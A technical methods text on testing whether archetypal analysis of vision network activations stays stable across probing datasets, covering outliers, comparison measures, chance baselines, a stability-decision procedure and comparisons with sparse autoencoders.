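Alcacer and colleagues also use agreement between repeated fits to help choose K, the number of archetypes. In an aerial image of Indiana, with 200 wavelengths measured at each of 145 × 145 pixels, six was the largest number of archetypes they could recover reliably. This approach suits a stability test because it gives a high refit baseline, which makes a drop caused by new images easier to see. The researcher should choose K from repeated fits to the reference dataset only, because picking the K at which two datasets agree best would bias the test toward finding stability. Alcacer and colleagues also describe information criteria, but say that no method for choosing K is universally accepted.

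### Outliers

Eugster and Leisch (2010), in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis*, warn that one outlier can break down the solution. Suppose each of the 15 points occurs ten times and one more point lies at (10,10). If the archetypes stay at the old corners, the outlier is 11.3 units from the triangle and adds 128 to the squared error. A triangle with corners at (2.3,0), (0,2.3) and (10,10) has a total squared error of only 87, even though it cuts off all three old corners. Under least squares, one point in 151 is enough to pull an archetype away from the rest. In a probing dataset, such a point might be a corrupted file or a blank image.

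Chen and colleagues reduce this effect with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small distances but only linearly with large ones. In the example, with the loss switching at a distance of 1, the penalty is 10.8 for the old corners and 40 for the triangle that reaches the outlier (omitting a constant common to both), so the archetypes stay close to the old corners.

They used this version on 36,600 pictures that Flickr returned for the search "Paris", many of which had nothing to do with the city. The 256 archetypes included the expected landmarks, but also football, graffiti, food and flowers. These archetypes describe what people upload under the name "Paris", so they still depend on the collection despite the robust method.

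A robust fit can complicate comparisons between datasets because it reduces the influence of any point far from the region the archetypes span, whether that point is a corrupted file or a valid image of a rare kind. If one dataset has 25 pictures of horses and another has 600, the method may treat the horses as outliers in the first and give them an archetype in the second. The archetypes then depend even more on how often each kind of image appears than they do under the ordinary method.

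A simpler check is to look at C, which gives each image's weight in each archetype. If one image has nearly all the weight, the researcher can inspect it, remove it and fit again. An archetype that disappears when a single ordinary photograph is removed is unlikely to reappear with a new dataset.

### Archetypes that are real images

Archetypoid analysis rules out chimeras by requiring each archetype to be an actual data point. In the objective, each row of C then contains a single 1, with zeros elsewhere. The researcher can look directly at the image behind each archetype.

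The restriction increases the error. For the 12 points with three archetypes, the best real points are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,2), which give an error of 1.2 instead of 1.0. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the standard algorithm tries swapping each chosen point for each unchosen one and recomputes the coordinates every time. With 10,000 images and ten archetypes, one round has 99,900 possible swaps.

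The restriction also means that two probing datasets with no images in common cannot share an archetypoid unless two different images happen to produce the same activation. Some movement is therefore almost certain, so a change in the chosen images does not by itself show that the archetypes are unstable. The researcher has to judge stability by how far the archetypoids move in activation space.

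### What happens as the sample grows

The convergence guarantee that Osting and colleagues prove for bounded data is weaker when there is no single best solution. The lowest achievable error still converges, but the archetypes may keep switching between equally good solutions. In one experiment, they fitted three archetypes to samples of between 4 and 30,033 points from an evenly filled disc, with 100 repetitions for each size. As the samples grew, the largest and smallest angles of the triangle formed by the archetypes approached the same value, so its shape converged to an equilateral triangle. But the triangle can point in any direction under the theory, so the archetypes' positions could differ greatly between two such fits at any sample size.

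The speed of convergence depends on how rare the extremes are. Osting and colleagues assume that a thin slice of thickness ε at the edge of the hull, in any direction, contains at least a share of the data proportional to ε^α. The exponent in their convergence rate is then 1/α, and the 1/*d* for a filled convex region is a special case. A large α means that very few data points lie near the edge, which weakens the guarantee. For example, if the activations at a corner come from one kind of photograph that makes up one in 5,000 images in the source, 37% of random samples of 5,000 images contain no such photographs. Two samples from the same source can therefore give different archetypes because one of them missed a corner.

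When the distribution is unbounded, Osting and colleagues restore convergence by adding a penalty on the spread of the archetypes. For 30,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the triangle formed by the archetypes had an area of 233 without the penalty and about 39 with a weak one. A stronger penalty moves the archetypes closer to the mean. The penalty makes the method more stable between samples, but it also makes the archetypes less extreme, and their positions depend on the penalty strength the researcher chooses.

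These theorems all describe the best possible solution, which the alternating algorithm may not find. They also assume that data points are drawn independently from one distribution, so they apply only to the mildest change of dataset, another random sample from the same source, and only if each image supplies one data point. Photographs and sketches come from two distributions, so their archetypes may converge to different limits. If they do, a larger sample makes the difference between the two sets of archetypes easier to measure but does not remove it.

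## Measuring whether two sets of archetypes agree

Fitting archetypes to one layer on two probing datasets gives two lists of K points, each in an arbitrary order. A researcher can compare where the points lie, how well each list reconstructs the other dataset, or how the two lists describe the same images. These comparisons don't measure how people interpret the archetypes.

### Pairing the archetypes

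The matching score pairs each archetype from dataset A with exactly one from dataset B and averages the similarity of the pairs. The usual similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score uses the best possible pairing π:

score(A, B) = max over π of (1/K) Σₖ cos(aₖ, b_π(k))

Two sets of ten archetypes can be paired one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Archetypal SAE* uses the same score to compare the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

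Here are the cosines for two sets of three archetypes:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| a₃ | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The best pairing is a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂, which averages (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.833. A common shortcut averages the highest number in each row instead, which gives 0.867. The result is higher because the shortcut uses b₃ twice and leaves b₂ without a partner, so it could hide an archetype that exists in only one dataset. The shortcut also gives a different result when applied to columns, where the highest numbers average 0.833.

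Alcacer and colleagues pair archetypes greedily, taking the closest pair first, then the closest remaining pair, and so on. This finds the best pairing for the table above but can fail in other cases. If a₁ has cosines of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, and a₂ has cosines of 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂, greedy pairing matches a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for an average of 0.50. The best pairing matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for an average of 0.80.

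For large dictionaries, the choice of pairing rule seems to make little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched sparse autoencoder features under both rules and found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), letting features share a partner gives a higher similarity only where a feature's most similar partner already has a match. With ten archetypes, however, a single shared partner affects a tenth of the average, and the Hungarian algorithm takes almost no time at that size.

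An average cosine can hide one archetype that has moved far. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, therefore also reports the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With so few archetypes, it is easy to list the cosine of every pair.

Cosine also ignores length. If a new image collection lacks the most extreme activations, the archetypes may move straight towards the mean, and their cosines (measured from the mean) stay at 1. Alcacer and colleagues give an alternative based on distance:

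similarity = 1 − (average squared distance between paired archetypes) / (total variance of the activations)

Identical sets score 1. The score can be negative, because two archetypes on opposite sides of the data may be further apart than a typical activation is from the mean. It is best to report both measures, because a high cosine with a low distance-based similarity suggests that the archetypes kept their directions but moved inwards or outwards.

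### Reconstructing the other dataset

Transfer fit measures how useful the archetypes from A are for describing B. The researcher keeps A's archetypes fixed, finds the mixture of them closest to each activation from B, and computes the variance explained:

R²(A→B) = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the closest mixtures) / (sum of squared distances to B's mean)

Suppose A's archetypes explain 0.72 of the variation in B, and B's own archetypes explain 0.80. The transfer fit is 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%. Dividing by B's own figure accounts for how hard B is to summarise with K points. The ratio alone is not enough, because 0.18 / 0.20 is also 90% even though neither set describes the layer well. Both figures should come from images of B that neither fit used, since B's own archetypes would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

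*Identifying and analyzing sepsis states* did a similar check on data from intensive-care patients. It compared six archetypes fitted to 90% of the samples with six fitted to all of them, and found an average relative error of 0.018 over 20 repetitions. The two sets also assigned the remaining 10% of samples to archetypes consistently. These results are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because both sets were fitted to mostly the same samples.

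Transfer fit depends on direction. In the earlier example, 15 points lie in a triangle, and 12 remain after removing those with a height above 2. The three archetypes of the 15 points are the triangle's corners, which reconstruct the 12 points perfectly. The 12 points' own three archetypes explain only 96% of their variance because they must lie inside the smaller hull, so the transfer fit is 104%. In the other direction, it is about 84%, because the smaller set's archetypes do not reach the missing corner. A result above 100% is not a mistake and can mean that one dataset has more extreme activations than the other.

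### Comparing the coordinates of the same images

To compare descriptions, the researcher takes a third set of N images and computes each image's coordinates with each set of archetypes. Let sₙₖ be the weight of archetype k for image n in the first description, and s′ₙₖ′ the weight of archetype k′ in the second.

Coordinates are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Pick an image at random, each with probability 1/N. Then draw one archetype from each set, independently, using the image's coordinates as the probabilities. The chance of drawing k and k′ from image n is sₙₖ × s′ₙₖ′, and averaging over the images gives

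p(k, k′) = (1/N) Σₙ sₙₖ s′ₙₖ′

If the two descriptions have nothing to do with each other, p(k, k′) equals p(k) × p(k′), the product of the average weights. Mutual information measures the departure from this:

MI = Σ p(k, k′) log [ p(k, k′) / (p(k) p(k′)) ]

The measure is zero for unrelated descriptions and does not depend on the order of the archetypes, so they do not need to be paired first. Alcacer and colleagues credit its use with archetypes to a study of brain scans. *Archetypal Analysis for Binary Data* (2025) uses it to compare ten runs on the same data.

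Mutual information needs rescaling, because its size depends on how mixed the images are. Take two images with coordinates (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) in both descriptions. The table of p(k, k′) has 0.41 on the diagonal and 0.09 elsewhere, and the mutual information is 0.22. If both images were pure, it would be 0.69, although the two descriptions are identical in either case. Alcacer and colleagues therefore divide by the average of what each description scores against itself:

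NMI = 2 MI(S, S′) / (MI(S, S) + MI(S′, S′))

Identical descriptions then always score 1. *The signed two-space proximity model for learning representations in protein–protein interaction networks* uses this version to measure the agreement of archetypes over five runs.

"Normalised mutual information" can also mean a version that divides by the entropies of the average weights, which is unsuitable for mixtures. It would give the two identical descriptions above a score of only 0.22 / 0.69 = 0.32. Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026) print this formula in *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*. With the mixing weights in their simulated data, it would give identical solutions a score of about 0.16. They report values near 1, so they presumably computed the other version.

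The choice of the third image set affects the result. If it contains no horses, an archetype near the horse activations can move without changing any coordinates much. A mix of held-out images from both probing datasets is a sensible default.

### What unrelated archetypes would score

Unrelated archetypes can have a high raw matching score because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and a layer's activations often lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. For instance, the stage outputs of a ResNet contain no negative numbers, so the cosine between any two of them is never negative.

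Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 3, and each archetype differs from it by one unit in a direction perpendicular to the mean and to all the other differences. Each archetype then has a squared length of 4, and the product of any two is 3, so their cosine is 3 / 4 = 0.75 even though they differ from the mean in unrelated ways. If two fits at this layer score 0.833, most of that is due to the shared mean. Chance correction rescales the score so that the chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1:

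(0.833 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.33

Subtracting the mean before computing the cosines (centring) gives the same answer here, (4 × 0.833 − 3) / 1 = 0.33. The two corrections can give different answers in a real layer, where archetypes lie at different distances from the mean.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that centring reduced the average cosine between pairs of cluster centres from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2, a vision transformer. As with scaling, the researcher should subtract the same reference mean from both sets of archetypes. The distance-based similarity, the transfer fit and the coordinates need no centring.

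#### Centring does not remove all chance agreement

The Hungarian algorithm chooses the best of many pairings, so some agreement arises by chance even after centring. This effect is largest when the activations vary along only a few directions. For example, two equilateral triangles with the same centre and random orientations in a plane have an average matching score of 0.83, and the score cannot fall below 0.50.

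The simplest control, random pairing, sets the chance level too low because it leaves out the choice of the best pairing. For the table of nine cosines above, the average over all possible pairings is 0.517, which would turn 0.833 into a corrected score of 0.66. A fairer control is to draw K random images from each dataset, treat their activations as archetypes, and match them with the Hungarian algorithm. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a chance distribution for the whole procedure. The same random images also provide chance levels for the transfer fit and the coordinates.

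Another way to estimate chance agreement is to scramble the data and fit again. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016) compared the agreement between clustering runs on real data with that on a randomised version, over 2,000 runs. For activations, a researcher could shuffle each channel's values across images. But shuffling removes the relationships between channels, so the scrambled activations spread over more dimensions than the real ones, which may make chance agreement look too low.

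Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a stricter correction for comparing different networks. They shuffle which image in one network's data corresponds to which in the other's, then set the zero point at the value that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, rather than at their average. This correction can change a conclusion. In their comparison of vision and language models, the correlation between one common similarity score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction.

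Shuffling images also works as a control for coordinates, but beating this control shows very little. Both descriptions come from the same frozen layer, so almost any two sets of spread-out reference points will describe images in related ways. Random images are the more demanding control. When the data points are tokens, the shuffle should keep each image's tokens together. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees require this kind of restriction when samples come in groups.

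#### Untrained networks

An untrained control repeats the procedure on the same architecture with random weights. A random convolutional layer still responds to brightness and edges, which nearly all photographs contain, so its archetypes might also agree across datasets. If the trained network's archetypes agree no better than these, they are still stable, but their stability may have little to do with what the network learned. The untrained network's score is a separate comparison, not a chance level to subtract, because its activations can have a quite different geometry from the trained network's.

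### The refit baseline

The refit baseline is the score between fits to the same dataset with different starting points and samples. Scores between different datasets are not expected to exceed it. A score of 0.85 between two datasets suggests that changing the images had no effect if the baseline is 0.86, but a clear effect if the baseline is 0.98.

Fitting each dataset 50 times, with five random starts on each of ten draws of images, gives 1,225 pairs of fits within a dataset and 2,500 between two datasets. Within a dataset, 100 pairs use the same draw and show the effect of the random start alone. The other 1,125 pairs also use different images, as pairs between datasets do, so they are the better baseline.

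Bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the original images with replacement, are less suitable as a baseline. *ParTIpy*, a software package for archetypal analysis, aligns archetypes across bootstrap samples and reports how much each one's position varies, which is a good way to find unreliable archetypes. But any two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original images, so their archetypes are likely to agree more than those from separate samples. Using them as the baseline could therefore make a dataset change look harmful when it isn't.

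The runs being compared must also start from different points. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs compared in earlier work on archetypal sparse autoencoders all began with identical dictionaries, so the distance between runs was zero before training. Their agreement at the end therefore did not show that they would converge from different starts. Archetypal analysis has the same problem if every fit begins from nearly the same FurthestSum points.

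Including badly converged fits in the baseline causes the opposite error. It makes the baseline too low, so a new dataset can match it more easily. *Combining electro- and magnetoencephalography data using directional archetypal analysis* observed many local minima and kept the best of 100 starts in each run.

The baseline also depends on K. Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup compared three fitting algorithms on simulated data with five true archetypes, and the algorithms' final losses were within 2% of each other in every setting. Agreement between random starts was nearly perfect when they fitted five archetypes. With 15, it fell for all three algorithms, to between 0.85 and 0.90 for continuous data and as low as 0.60 to 0.65 for categorical data. A score of 0.87 between two image collections could therefore indicate a real change at K = 5 but reflect only the variation between random starts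 at K = 15.

### Confidence intervals

Repeated fits show how much the score varies with the starting point, and resampling the images shows how much it depends on which images were sampled. The two methods can give different ranges. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) clustered outputs of language models and measured the share of a held-out group of 251 that fell into one cluster. Across 50 random starts, the share ranged from 71% to 82%. Resampling the held-out group 10,000 times gave a 95% interval of 77% to 87% for a single fit.

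For coordinates, resampling only the third image set while keeping the archetypes fixed takes little compute, but the resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty in the archetypes. A full interval requires resampling the probing images, refitting the archetypes and recomputing the score each time. Resampling should again use whole images rather than tokens. The 2,500 comparisons between datasets come from only 100 fits, so treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

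Resampling with replacement can never produce an activation more extreme than those in the original sample, and it misses any given image 37% of the time. The resampled archetypes can therefore move inwards but not beyond the original hull, so the interval may understate how far new images would push them outwards. New images from the same source are better when available.

### When the measures disagree

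Different ways of comparing prototypes often lead to the same conclusion. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired dictionary atoms in a vision transformer either by direction or by their responses to 50,000 shared images, and both pairings ranked the competing methods identically on all three of the paper's scores. However, the paper compared different random starts on the same data. Two small examples show how far the measures can diverge when the data change.

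In the first case, all activations lie at the six corners of a regular hexagon, one unit from the centre. Dataset A has 11 images at each odd-numbered corner and 10 at each even-numbered one, and dataset B has the reverse. With K = 3, the best archetypes are the odd corners for A and the even corners for B.

In the second example, A's images lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, two units from the centre. B's lie in the same three directions but one unit from the centre. In both examples, the third image set has one image at each of the six positions.

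| Measure | Hexagon | Smaller triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distance-based similarity | 0 | 0.75 |
| Transfer fit, A to B | 99% | 100% |
| Transfer fit, B to A | 99% | 75% |
| NMI of coordinates | 1.12 | 0.73 |
| Average share of an image's mixture that changes | 50% | 17% |

In the hexagon, a slight change in class balance turns the three archetypes by 60 degrees, which gives the lowest matching score possible for two equilateral triangles with the same centre. Either set still reconstructs both datasets about equally well, so checking only the transfer fit would miss the change. The archetypes turn because K = 3 is too small for a shape with six corners. With K = 6, both datasets would give the same archetypes.

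The NMI of 1.12 is also misleading. Alcacer and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula allows higher values. Each odd corner is opposite an even one, and no image mixes the two, so one description is informative about the other. Their mutual information is 0.41, while each description's mutual information with itself is only 0.36 because half of its images are mixtures. The NMI therefore exceeds 1 even though every image that was purely one archetype has become half one and half another.

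The measure in the last row of the table guards against this. After pairing the archetypes, the researcher adds up the absolute differences between an image's two lists of coordinates and halves the total. A result of 50% means that half of the image's mixture has moved to other archetypes. This percentage is easier to interpret than NMI, but it depends on how the archetypes are paired.

In the smaller triangle, the cosine does not detect the change at all, because B's archetypes lie in the right directions but do not reach A's images. Of the two transfer fits, only the one from B to A reveals this, so the fit needs to be measured both ways.

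Which disagreement matters depends on how the archetypes are used. The hexagon result is acceptable for summarizing the layer's activations compactly, but not for saying that an image is "mostly archetype 2".

### Deciding whether a layer counts as stable

No cut-off for stability is generally accepted. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if it has a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every other run, and unstable if it has no such match in any other run. Features that match in only some runs are left unlabeled. An undecided category is useful for layers too, but a fixed cosine cut-off does not account for chance or the refit baseline. The procedure below accounts for both. Its thresholds of 0.5 and 90% are conventions, which a researcher can change before seeing the results.

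1. Choose K from repeated fits to the reference dataset, and fix the layers, measures and thresholds.
2. Check that each dataset's own archetypes explain clearly more variance than K random images do. If they do not, the archetypes are a poor summary of the layer, and their stability is of little interest.
3. Compute the chance level and the refit baseline, using the lower of the two datasets' baselines. If the chance-corrected baseline is below 0.5, the layer is untestable at this K, because the fits do not repeat well enough even without new images.
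4. Compute the share of repeatable agreement that survives the change of dataset: (score between datasets − chance) / (baseline − chance). Find its 95% interval by recomputing all three numbers on each resample.
5. Call the positions stable if the whole interval lies above 90%, changed if it all lies below, and undecided otherwise.
6. Compare the distance-based similarity, the transfer fit in both directions and the change in coordinates with their own refit baselines. Call the layer stable only if these agree with the matching score. If they do not, report which properties changed.

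The next table applies steps 3 to 5 to four invented layers. For simplicity, its intervals treat the chance level and the baseline as exact.

| Layer | Chance | Refit baseline | Score between datasets (95% interval) | Share that survives | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 97% (94–100%) | Stable |
| X | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.88 (0.84–0.91) | 88% (75–97%) | Undecided |
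| Y | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.62 (0.57–0.67) | 53% (45–62%) | Changed |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 (0.62–0.68) | 83% (33–133%) | Untestable |

A fixed cut-off of 0.7 would have classified X as stable and not distinguished Y from Z. The images clearly matter in Y, but the archetypes in Z are hardly repeatable even on one dataset, so Z's low score can't be used to judge the effect of the images.

Step 5 requires the whole interval to lie above the threshold because failing to find a difference is not evidence of stability. With only a few fits, the interval is so wide that almost any layer would be compatible with no change. If the result is undecided, more images or more fits are needed.

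Testing many layers also makes it likely that some intervals will miss the true value. The worked design for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 has 17 combinations of layer and data point and six changes beyond a fresh sample, or 102 comparisons. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so about five of the 102 would miss. The risk is greatest for a researcher who reports only the most stable layer, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrects for this by shuffling the images 500 times, finding the best-scoring layers after each shuffle, and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Each shuffle is applied to every layer, which preserves the relationships between layers. For archetypes, reporting every layer is simpler and avoids the selection.

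## Other ways to learn prototypes, and how repeatable they are

Archetypal analysis is one of several methods that summarise a layer by a set of learned points. The others place their prototypes elsewhere in activation space, so a new probing dataset affects them differently. Researchers have tested how repeatable some of these methods are on large vision networks, but mostly by refitting them on the same images.

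### One problem, several sets of rules

*Archetypal SAE* presents the common methods as versions of one problem. Let X be the table of activations, as before. Each method looks for a dictionary D, with one prototype per row, and a table of codes Z, with the amount of each prototype in each activation. It minimises

‖X − ZD‖²

and the methods differ in their rules for Z and D.

| Method | Codes | Prototypes |
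|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1, otherwise zeros | Free; the best position is the average of a group |
| Archetypal analysis | Non-negative, summing to one | Mixtures of activations |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Free |
| Convex-NMF | Non-negative | Mixtures of activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Output of a small network, mostly zeros | Free |

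K-means describes each activation only by its nearest centre. Each centre is the average of the activations in its group, so the centres depend on how many images of each kind the probing dataset contains. In the triangle example, 1,000 extra copies of one interior point therefore moved all three centres but none of the archetypes. Losing a single extreme image, however, hardly moves a centre that averages thousands of activations.

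NMF drops the condition that the codes sum to one. Only the directions of the prototypes from the origin then matter, because a larger code can make up for a shorter prototype. For example, the prototypes (1,0) and (0,1) exactly reproduce all 15 points in the triangle with corners (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). The point (1,2) is one times the first prototype plus two times the second. Removing the three points with a height above 2 changed the archetypes, but these two prototypes are still the only solution, because (0,1) and (0,2) remain on the vertical axis.

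Removing all five points on the vertical axis has a larger effect. The steepest remaining point is (1,3), and any second prototype with a direction between (1,3) and (0,1) gives zero error, so two fits to the same data could disagree. Convex-NMF avoids this ambiguity because a mixture of the remaining points cannot be steeper than (1,3).

Ordinary NMF needs non-negative activations. The stage outputs of a ResNet meet this requirement, but the tokens of a vision transformer can be negative, so researchers use Semi-NMF or Convex-NMF for transformers. Unlike archetypal analysis, all three NMF methods depend on where the origin is, so adding the same vector to every activation can change their results completely.

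A sparse autoencoder computes the codes with an encoder, which multiplies the activation by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets most of the results to zero. The dictionary then rebuilds the activation from the few codes that remain. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest codes, and a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps those above a threshold. The older "vanilla" kind instead penalizes the total size of the codes. The dictionary usually has several times as many atoms as an activation has numbers.

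The probing dataset affects both the encoder and the dictionary. In each training step, the reconstruction error changes an atom only through data points whose code for that atom is not zero, so a dataset without horses cannot train an atom to represent horses.

### Prototypes that the user picks

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes SimplEx, a method that uses a set of examples chosen by the user, called the corpus, instead of learned prototypes. The user runs the corpus through the trained network. For a new image, SimplEx finds the point in the convex hull of the corpus activations that is closest to the image's own activation. The weights that produce this point show which corpus examples the image resembles. Archetypal analysis calculates an image's coordinates in the same way, but with archetypes in place of the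 corpus.

The method applies to the last hidden layer and requires the network's class scores to be a linear function of that layer's activations. A mixture of activations then gives the same mixture of scores. If an image's activation is 60% corpus example A's and 40% corpus example B's, and their scores for "cat" are 5 and 2, the image's score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. In an earlier layer, the mixture weights would still describe the activation, but they would no longer give the class scores, because the later layers are nonlinear.

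By design, the prototypes in SimplEx depend entirely on the images the user chooses, called the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to understand a risk model in terms of patients she knows. The prototypes are identical every time the same corpus is used, although their weights may not be unique. If the user changes the corpus, the explanation changes too, but the user knows the reason.

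SimplEx also reports the corpus residual, which is the distance between an image's activation and the closest mixture of corpus activations. A large residual suggests that the corpus cannot explain the image. For example, if the corpus activations are (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3), the point (1,2) has a residual of zero because it is one third of the second and two thirds of the third. The point (2,2) lies outside the triangle they form, and its residual is 0.71.

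In a real layer, nearly every image will have some residual, since new activations rarely fall inside the hull of old ones. A user therefore needs to know what residual is normal before treating a high one as a warning. The user can then use residuals to find the individual images that archetypes from another dataset fail to describe, whereas transfer fit gives only one figure for the whole dataset.

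### How much sparse autoencoders change between runs

*Archetypal SAE* measured repeatability on three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT) and two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet50). The activations came from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. One pass over the images gave more than 250 million tokens for DINOv2 and more than 60 million for ConvNeXt, and training took 50 passes.

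The main stability comparison covers four of these networks and several sparsity levels for each method. The most detailed results are for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and 90% of the codes at zero. Stability here is the matching score averaged over four runs. The last column is one minus the cosine between an atom and its closest real activation, so a low value means the atoms resemble real data.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from real data |
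|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

Among the established methods, those that reconstruct best repeat worst. The last row is the remedy that the paper proposes.

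In a plain-language account of their work in *Archetypal SAEs*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning that almost half the concepts are replaced between one run and the next. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every atom has a partner 60 degrees away. The paper's own example is a partial match of this kind, in which the second most important atom for "rabbit" in one run has a best match with a cosine of 0.58 in another.

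Autoencoders trained on language models have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with 131,000 atoms, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B from different random starts, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders were again less repeatable than those with a penalty on code size. This ranking may not be general, because Brzozowski and Chung cite another study that found TopK more consistent. They mention that different numbers of unused atoms may explain part of the conflict.

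Atoms from different runs can also match poorly while spanning similar spaces. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually, but they reflect low-dimensional regions that do reappear. For example, two runs may find the same plane but use different axes within it. Their matching score would be low, even though either set of atoms could describe the plane well. Archetypes of an evenly filled disc have the same problem.

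The data themselves can determine whether an atom is repeatable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theory in which the stability of a pair of features depends on the range of values each takes while the other is inactive. Two features with similar directions are unstable if they are never inactive together. Correlated features can become stable if the data include points that extend the relevant convex hull.

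The paper tested its condition on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features. But one pair that met the condition on the original text failed it on a different kind of text, because the narrower feature never occurred there without the broader one. A dictionary that is optimal for one dataset may therefore not be optimal for another, even if both are fitted perfectly.

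### Keeping the atoms close to real activations

The remedy in *Archetypal SAE* uses one of the two rules of archetypal analysis, that each atom must be a mixture of real activations. The codes must be non-negative and sparse but need not sum to one, so they cannot be read as percentages. An activation well outside the convex hull of the atoms can still be reconstructed exactly if it is a non-negative combination of them.

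Applying the rule directly is impractical. With 2,000 atoms and 250 million tokens, the table of weights would have 500 billion entries. The method therefore first reduces the tokens to 32,000 k-means centres and builds the atoms from those:

D = WB

Here B contains the fixed centres, and W contains the mixing weights, which training adjusts. W has only 64 million entries. The relaxed variant, D = WB + Λ, adds a small correction to each atom and limits the correction's length to a chosen value δ. This lets atoms move slightly outside the hull of the centres. It brings the variance explained on DINOv2 to within 0.2 percentage points of the TopK autoencoder's, with a stability of 0.927 compared with the autoencoder's 0.542.

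Despite the name, the atoms need not lie at the extremes of the data. Each centre is the average of almost 8,000 tokens if the groups are of similar size, and averages lie inside the hull. In the paper's tests on DINOv2, k-means worked better than building B from outliers or from the corners of the hull in ten dimensions. The atoms are therefore sensitive to the mix of images, as k-means is, while archetypes avoid this sensitivity when there are enough of them.

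Two benchmarks test whether the atoms are useful as well as repeatable. The first compares them with the classifier's weight vector for each class and averages the best alignment over the classes. With 32,000 atoms, the relaxed variant (δ = 1) scored 0.50 on the standard ViT, 0.62 on ResNet50 and 0.56 on ConvNeXt, while TopK scored 0.29, 0.31 and 0.17. But with 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, the relaxed variant scored 0.12, below TopK's 0.17.

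The classifier's weights do not depend on the probing images, so this benchmark helps test whether prototypes belong to the network, which repeatability alone cannot show. However, the comparison is possible only at the layer that feeds the classifier.

The second benchmark uses collages of four objects, such as gems or birds, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. It checks whether some atom is active exactly when a given object is present. On DINOv2, accuracy averaged 94.8% for the strict archetypal variant, 81.4% for TopK and 76.8% for k-means. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the gap between 81% and 95% is larger than it looks.

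The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ:

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

Here k is the number of atoms, A and A′ are the two tables of activations, and ε is the maximum difference between the tables. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second term remains even when the tables are identical. In that case, the bound for ten atoms and 10,000 activations of length one is 632. But two sets of ten atoms inside that hull can differ by at most 6.3, so the bound holds for every possible pair of dictionaries, and the evidence for stability has to come from the experiments.

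### The influence of a shared starting point

The archetypal runs started from identical dictionaries because they shared centres and initial weights W. The ordinary autoencoders did not have this advantage. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish *stability*, meaning agreement at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, meaning that runs with different starting points move towards the same solution.

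They tested stabilisation on Pythia-160m, a small language model, by tracking the distance between two dictionaries during training. The distance was one minus the cosine between each atom and its nearest counterpart, after centring. With random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens for ordinary TopK autoencoders, but only to about 0.35 for archetypal ones. With the shared start, the archetypal distance stayed at zero throughout. So in this model, the convex-hull rule did not help the runs converge and seems to have slowed them.

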